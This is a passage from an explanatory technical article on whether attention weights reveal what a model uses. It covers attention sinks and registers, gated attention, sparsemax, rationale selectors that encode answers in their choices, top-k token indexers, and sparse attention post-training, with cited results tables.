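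Their remedy was to add registers, which are extra trained tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. The model can use them for this computation instead of the patches. Four registers increase the model's computation by less than 2%. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) describes the resulting maps as easier to interpret, with accuracy the same or better, and *ViT-5* (2026) includes four registers by default. A model may need fewer. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) built one token to replace four trained registers, and its contribution to the other tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.834 with that of the four registers.

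Adding registers moves the attention sinks but doesn't show what the sinks do. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that two kinds of sink look identical in an attention map. One kind has a value vector less than a fifth of the usual length, which lets the head output almost nothing. The other has a value vector of normal length and broadcasts nearly the same vector to every position. Both kinds exist in the same vision transformer, and both persist when it has registers.

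They checked this by changing the values. For the first kind of sink, setting the value to zero changed little, while replacing it with an ordinary patch's value was much more disruptive. For the broadcasting kind, setting the value to zero had a large effect, but replacing it with the corresponding sink's value from a different image had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary patch's value. The model therefore depends on what these sinks broadcast, but they broadcast largely the same thing for every image. In such a case, even a large weight multiplied by a long vector does not show that the model used what is in that part of the picture.

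### A gate that lets a head write nothing

If heads use sinks to switch themselves off, a direct way of doing so should make many sinks unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a sigmoid gate after the weighted average:

$$\text{output}_i = \sigma(W_g x_i) \odot \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

The gate depends on $x_i$, the vector at the attending position. It has a separate value for each entry of each head's output, and all these values can be near zero at once.

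Qiu and colleagues tested many variants on a language model that has 15 billion parameters and uses 2.5 billion of them for each token. The table gives the average gate value, the share of attention on the first token, and perplexity.

| Gate | Average value | First-token weight | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One per entry of each head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
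| One per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the values, before averaging | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The sink nearly disappeared only when each head had its own gate, the gate depended on the attending token, and it could close almost completely. A gate that couldn't go below 0.5 left the sink almost unchanged. The fifth variant gates each value using the token that supplies it, so the gate can't adapt to the attending token, and most of the sink remained. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) likewise reports that gates removed sinks when they were based on the current hidden vector, but not when they were based only on position or on the original token.

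The best gate also raised the score on the MMLU knowledge test from 58.8 to 60.8, and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 52.9 to 55.3. Extra parameters don't explain the gains, since adding heads with as many parameters as the best gate lowered perplexity only to 5.953, while using one gate per head lowered it to 5.792 with less than a hundredth as many added parameters.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from letting heads do nothing. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of it to non-linearity, because the gate separates the value and output matrices, which would otherwise act as a single linear step. Rescaling each head's output to a standard size, without a gate, also adds non-linearity there, and it produced about two thirds of the improvement in perplexity. Multiplying by fixed numbers is linear, and the output matrix could do it just as well, so non-linearity can't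 explain the effect of the gate that is the same for every input, although Qiu and colleagues say it does.

The gate helped most on texts longer than those used in training. Qiu and colleagues trained models with and without the gate on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and the two scored almost the same at that length on RULER, a set of long-text tests. When they stretched the position encoding to cover 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 at the new length and the ordinary one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the sink depends on a balance of attention scores that the stretching upsets, but they don't have a full theoretical explanation.

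Adding a gate does not guarantee that a model will use it. In Rizwan and colleagues' tiny models, a gate reduced the first token's share only from 31.6% to 26.1%, well within the variation between runs. The average gate value was 0.686, so the gates were still mostly open after the short training. Gating can also change the kind of sink that forms. In a vision transformer that Fesser and colleagues trained, adding the gate eliminated the do-nothing sinks they could detect, but broadcasting sinks increased from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. Classification accuracy rose slightly, from 60.2% to 61.0%.

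Several large language models released in 2026 use such gates. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) follows Qiu's design and cites smaller sinks and better performance on long texts among its reasons. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same kind of gate in the quarter of Qwen3.5's layers that use full attention. Rizwan and colleagues report one in the full-attention layers of Kimi K3, which are 24 of its 93 layers. Three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use a form of linear attention, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a sigmoid gate on their output too. Those layers have no softmax, so the gate must help them in some way other than freeing heads from having to spread a full unit of weight.

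These results show that attention weights alone are not a complete gating mechanism. Because the weights always sum to 1, a head can select nothing only by attending to a position that contributes almost nothing to the output. Such positions emerged during training in many models without being designed in, which is good evidence that a large part of a head's function is to control whether it reads anything at all.

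A separate gate removes much of the misleading weight on the first token, but a heatmap of attention weights doesn't show the gate's value. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) notes that when the gate is nearly closed, the output is close to zero regardless of where the attention falls. A head with a gate of 0.01 can put a weight of 0.9 on a word and pass on less than 1% of its value.

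## Does forcing attention to pick a few inputs make it a true selection?

Softmax gives every visible position some weight. Some designs instead set most weights to exactly zero, so the excluded vectors add nothing to the average, however large they are. The model may still have used the words at those positions if earlier steps mixed information about them into the selected vectors, or if that information can reach the output another way.

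### Weights of exactly zero

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, introduced the function that TabNet uses to select columns. Sparsemax returns the valid set of weights that lies closest to the scores $z$:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(z) = \underset{p_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i p_i = 1}{\arg\min} \sum_i (p_i - z_i)^2, \qquad p_i = \max(0,\ z_i - \tau)$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the value that makes the weights sum to 1. For the scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.1 in the TabNet example, keeping all three positions would require a $\tau$ of (1.9 − 1)/3 = 0.3. That would make the third weight negative, so the third position drops out. With the other two positions, $\tau$ is (1.8 − 1)/2 = 0.4 and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 1, 0 and 0, because any position whose score is at least 1 below the highest gets a weight of 0.

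As with softmax, the weights depend only on the differences between scores, so a zero shows only that other positions scored higher.

Martins and Astudillo tested sparsemax attention on pairs of sentences, where a model had to decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Sparsemax attention got 82.20% right, softmax attention 82.08% and a model without attention 80.99%, so setting some weights to zero did not reduce accuracy. In one pair, the first sentence described a boy riding a camel while talking on his phone, and the second said that he was riding an animal. Only "rides", "on" and "camel" had nonzero weights. Martins and Astudillo call such selections more interpretable, based on four examples.

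Information can also bypass the attention layer in their network. A recurrent network reads the first sentence, and its last state becomes the starting state of the network that reads the second. The classifier receives the final state of that second network as well as the attention average. A word in the first sentence can therefore affect the answer even if its attention weight is zero.

### Sparse weights over mixed vectors

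In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether sparser attention makes it easier to find the words a model relied on. They trained recurrent and transformer classifiers on film reviews and newsgroup posts. They then used gradients to measure how widely the influence on each hidden state was spread over the input words, on a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (every word has the same influence).

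| Encoder and attention | Film reviews | Newsgroup posts | Single review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Recurrent, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

With either function, a typical hidden state drew on many words, so selecting a few hidden states doesn't narrow the input to a few words. Meister and colleagues suspect that sparse attention encourages the encoder to mix words more. The table doesn't support this, since the spread fell slightly in five of the six comparisons.

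Meister and colleagues also found that attention weights agreed less with the importance of the words as attention became sparser. Part of this drop may come from their measure of agreement, a version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties, because sparse weights contain many ties at zero. If 5 words out of 100 have distinct nonzero weights, the correlation with an untied ranking can't exceed about 0.31, even if the weights identify the five most important words in the right order. They also say that importance spread over more words as sparsity increased, but the correlations they list are negative, which by their definitions would mean the opposite, so this result is unclear. Their more cautious conclusion, that they found no evidence that sparse attention makes these classifiers easier to interpret, holds up better.

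### Selecting words before the model mixes them

A more secure way to exclude a word is to remove it before the predicting network reads anything. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built a model of this kind from two networks. The selector reads the whole text, gives each word a probability and draws a 1 or a 0 for it. The predictor then reads only the words marked 1. Training minimises the expected value of

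$$\lVert \hat y(z) - y\rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

where $z_t$ is the mark on word $t$, $\hat y(z)$ is the prediction from the chosen words and $y$ is the correct answer. The second term penalises long selections, and the third penalises scattered ones. Because the choice is random, the selector learns from sampled selections, much as hard attention does in captioning. Nobody tells it which words are right.

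Lei and colleagues tested their model on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. In 994 test reviews, people had marked which sentences dealt with which aspect. When the model selected about 14% of the words to predict the appearance rating, 96% of those words came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% of the words with the largest weights in an attention model. For palate, the figures were 80% and 65%.

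These figures measure plausibility, since they compare the selection with human labels. The evidence for faithfulness is the design, because changing an unselected word cannot change the prediction if the selection stays the same. But such a change can alter the selection, since the selector reads the whole input.

### A selector that signals the answer

That gap leads to the serious objection that the selector can predict the class itself and encode it in its choice of words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two classes, where the selector picks the first word of the text for one class and the last word for the other. The selection is short, and the predictions can be perfect because the predictor needs only the word's position, but the chosen word explains nothing.

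In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained an existing method, L2X, to classify images of handwritten digits from a single selected pixel, and it got 96.0% right. An independent evaluator, trained on random subsets of pixels, got only 11.4% right from the same selections, little better than guessing. The choice among 784 pixels can carry about 9.6 bits, more than the 3.3 needed to name one of ten digits, so the selected pixel's position can encode the answer. They also prove that, when the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution for a jointly trained selector and predictor with a penalty on selection size uses at most one feature.

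Joint training can also hide inputs that determine which other inputs matter. In one artificial dataset, the sign of an eleventh variable determines whether the answer depends on variables 1 and 2 or on variables 3 to 6. The selector can read the eleventh variable and pass on the relevant group without including the eleventh variable itself. Across three such datasets, jointly trained methods selected this variable in 24% to 62% of cases, although it mattered in all of them.

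One of several proposed remedies, from Yu and colleagues, adds a third network that predicts the answer from the words left out, and penalises the selector when that network succeeds. On short beer reviews, this lowered the third network's accuracy from 85.8% to 73.6% for the selector most prone to signalling, while the main predictor lost 1.7 points. The penalty forces the selector to include the real evidence, but the arrangement of its choices could still signal the answer to the predictor.

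Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, train the two parts separately. An ordinary classifier scores the words, for instance by attention, and a new classifier learns from the top-scoring words alone. The scores needn't be faithful to the first classifier, because the selected words are used to explain the second. Training never rewards the scorer for encoding information for the second classifier in its choice of words, but the second classifier can still learn any code the selections happen to contain.

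In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) checked for such codes by training another network to predict a model's decision from only the positions of the selected words.

| Texts | Random guessing | Joint training (Lei) | Separate training (Jain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50% | 69.1% | 54.2% |
| Single review sentences | 50% | 59.7% | 52.2% |
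| News topics | 25% | 41.4% | 35.4% |
| Medical trials | 33.3% | 33.5% | 38.9% |

Separate training reduced the leak on three of these datasets but didn't remove it. Jacovi and Goldberg note that the result doesn't prove that the predictors used this information. Some of the leak could also have a harmless cause, for example if evidence tends to come earlier in articles on one topic than on another.

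Jethani and colleagues' remedy is to train the predictor on random selections, so it can't learn the selector's code. On the digits, their method got 93.8% right, and the independent evaluator still got 86.7% right from the method's selections. Two radiologists ranked its selections on 50 chest X-rays against those of three jointly trained methods. Its average rank was 1.08, and the next best was 2.29.

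Even forcing the model to select a few inputs doesn't reveal why the selector chose them. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a selector that reaches its decision from one passage, then hands over another that will lead the predictor to the same answer. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reports that using pretrained language models as the selector and predictor makes the problem worse. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) found this kind of signalling in most cases with the network it used, usually through position.

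### Soft attention that hardens in training

Softmax can also come close to a hard choice without any special design. Multiplying the scores 2, 1 and 0 by five raises the top weight from 0.67 to 0.993. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023) that gradient descent can push attention in this direction. They study a single attention layer in which one trained vector $p$ scores each key $k_t$ by their dot product. As training continues, $p$ grows without limit and its direction approaches that of the solution to

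$$\min \lVert p\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad (k_{\text{selected}} - k_t)\cdot p \ge 1 \ \text{ for every other token } t \text{ in each training text}$$

This is the problem a support vector machine solves. Its solution separates the selected token in each text from the others by the widest possible margin. As $p$ gets longer, every gap between scores widens, so the weight of the selected token approaches 1.

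The assumptions are restrictive. In the main result, the part of the model that turns the average into a prediction stays fixed while $p$ is trained. On general data, $p$ must also start in a direction close enough to the solution, so which tokens are selected can depend on the starting point. Training must continue indefinitely, with no limit on how large $p$ can grow. In practice, training stops, often penalises large parameters, and never brings a softmax weight to exactly zero.

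Trained transformers often don't behave this way. The bracket models that Wen and colleagues studied could solve their task with nearly equal attention weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes transformer heads' attention patterns as usually diffuse. The theorem explains how attention can become selective, but we can't assume that a particular head has become selective.

### Picking a fixed number of tokens

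Large language models now use exact zeros to save computation. With full attention, a text twice as long needs about four times as many scores. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that adds a small scoring network, the indexer, to each attention layer. For each token $t$, the layer works as follows:

1. The indexer compares $t$ with every earlier token $s$, using its own small queries $q_{t,j}$ and keys $k_s$, which are separate from those of the main attention: $$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s)$$ The sum runs over the indexer's heads, and the weights $w_{t,j}$ depend on $t$.
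2. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
3. The main attention applies softmax to those tokens only.

The last token in a text of 128,000 tokens therefore attends to 1.6% of the tokens before it. The layer excludes no tokens when the text is shorter than 2,048 tokens.

*IndexCache* (2026) explains that the indexer learns by imitation. At first, only the indexer trains, and it learns to match the distribution of the layer's full attention. The whole model then trains with the selection switched on, but the indexer still learns only from the imitation target, not from the prediction loss. Unlike Lei's selector, it therefore isn't directly rewarded for signaling the answer. It also has the same limits as attention weights, since it learns where the model would have attended rather than which tokens would change the output.

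DeepSeek made the new model by continuing to train an earlier one, and sparse attention was the only change to the architecture. Comparing the two models is therefore a fairly direct test of how much sparse attention hurts performance, although the extra training could offset a small loss.

Other developers have adopted the design. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) lists GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 among the models that use it, and *LiteTopK* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V4. On long sequences, the indexer becomes the bottleneck because it still has to score every earlier token.

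If a layer doesn't pick a token for a query, none of its heads reads that token directly. This excludes the token more firmly than a softmax weight of 0.001 would, but only for that query in that layer. Suppose a contract states a deadline in token 500, and the layer doesn't pick token 500 when the model writes its answer. An earlier layer may already have copied the deadline to token 9,000, which the layer does pick. A later layer may also pick token 500, because each layer makes its own selection, though *Multi-layer Indexer* reports that neighbouring layers choose strongly overlapping sets. If each layer picks 2,048 tokens per query, two layers can in principle reach 2,048 × 2,048 positions, or about 4.2 million, which is more than a million-token text contains.

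Being picked is also weak evidence that a token is relevant, because the layer always picks 2,048 tokens. If only three matter, it still picks 2,045 others. All the earlier questions about attention weights still apply to the softmax weights over the picked tokens.

### Sparsity for the sake of interpretability

If mixing across layers is what undermines the zeros, a natural response is to make every layer sparse. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this to two trained language models, GPT-2 and OLMo-7B. They added an on-off gate to every connection between two tokens:

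$$A_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)\big), \qquad \text{output} = \Big[A \odot \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big)\Big]V$$

Each gate is 1 with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$ and otherwise 0. The remaining weights aren't rescaled, so a head can close all its gates and output nothing, without needing an attention sink. The exclusion is slightly incomplete because softmax still runs over all the visible tokens, so a token behind a closed gate can reduce the weights of the others, even though its value contributes nothing.

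Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a limit:

$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{loss} \le \text{limit}$$

An automatically adjusted multiplier increases the pressure to close gates while the loss is below the limit and reduces it when the loss exceeds the limit.

| Model | Connections kept | Original loss | Limit on loss |
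|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.22% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.44% | 2.25 | 2.29 |

Both models finished within 0.01 of the limit. Their increases in loss correspond to about 2% and 4% more perplexity, so Draye and colleagues slightly overstate the result in saying that the models keep their original loss. Attention is still extremely sparse. On the 64-token texts used for GPT-2, the average head had fewer than ten open connections for the whole text. A design that picks a fixed number of tokens per query couldn't be this sparse, because even one token per query would open about 64 connections.

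The sparse models were also easier to analyse. In a task that involves copying a string of letters, Draye and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads that accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. The set had 61 heads in the ordinary GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse one, most of which showed a clean induction pattern. Across all their tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. When the sparse GPT-2 completed "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small", five heads carried most of the effect from "large" to the answer, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model.

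This doesn't contradict the result from Meister and colleagues, because they made the attention over the encoder's outputs sparse while the encoder could still mix words freely. In a transformer, attention is the only step that moves information between positions, so closing gates in every layer limits the mixing itself. It also makes the search for a circuit faster, because a closed connection carries no information. For one kind of analysis, the time per prompt fell from several hours to several minutes.

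The smaller circuits describe the retrained models, and the original GPT-2 may do the same tasks differently. Draye and colleagues trained on texts of only 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo, and left the feed-forward layers dense. They warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* compares this approach with making a model's parameters sparse, which also gives much smaller circuits but makes training unstable and hard to scale. It lists the need to fine-tune an already trained model as the main drawback of sparse attention. Draye and colleagues tested only two model sizes, so it is unknown whether the penalty stays small in the largest models. Madsen and colleagues measured the penalty for a different approach, in which a model makes its predictions partly through concepts that people can name. That penalty stayed small and didn't grow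 over a thousandfold range of training computation.
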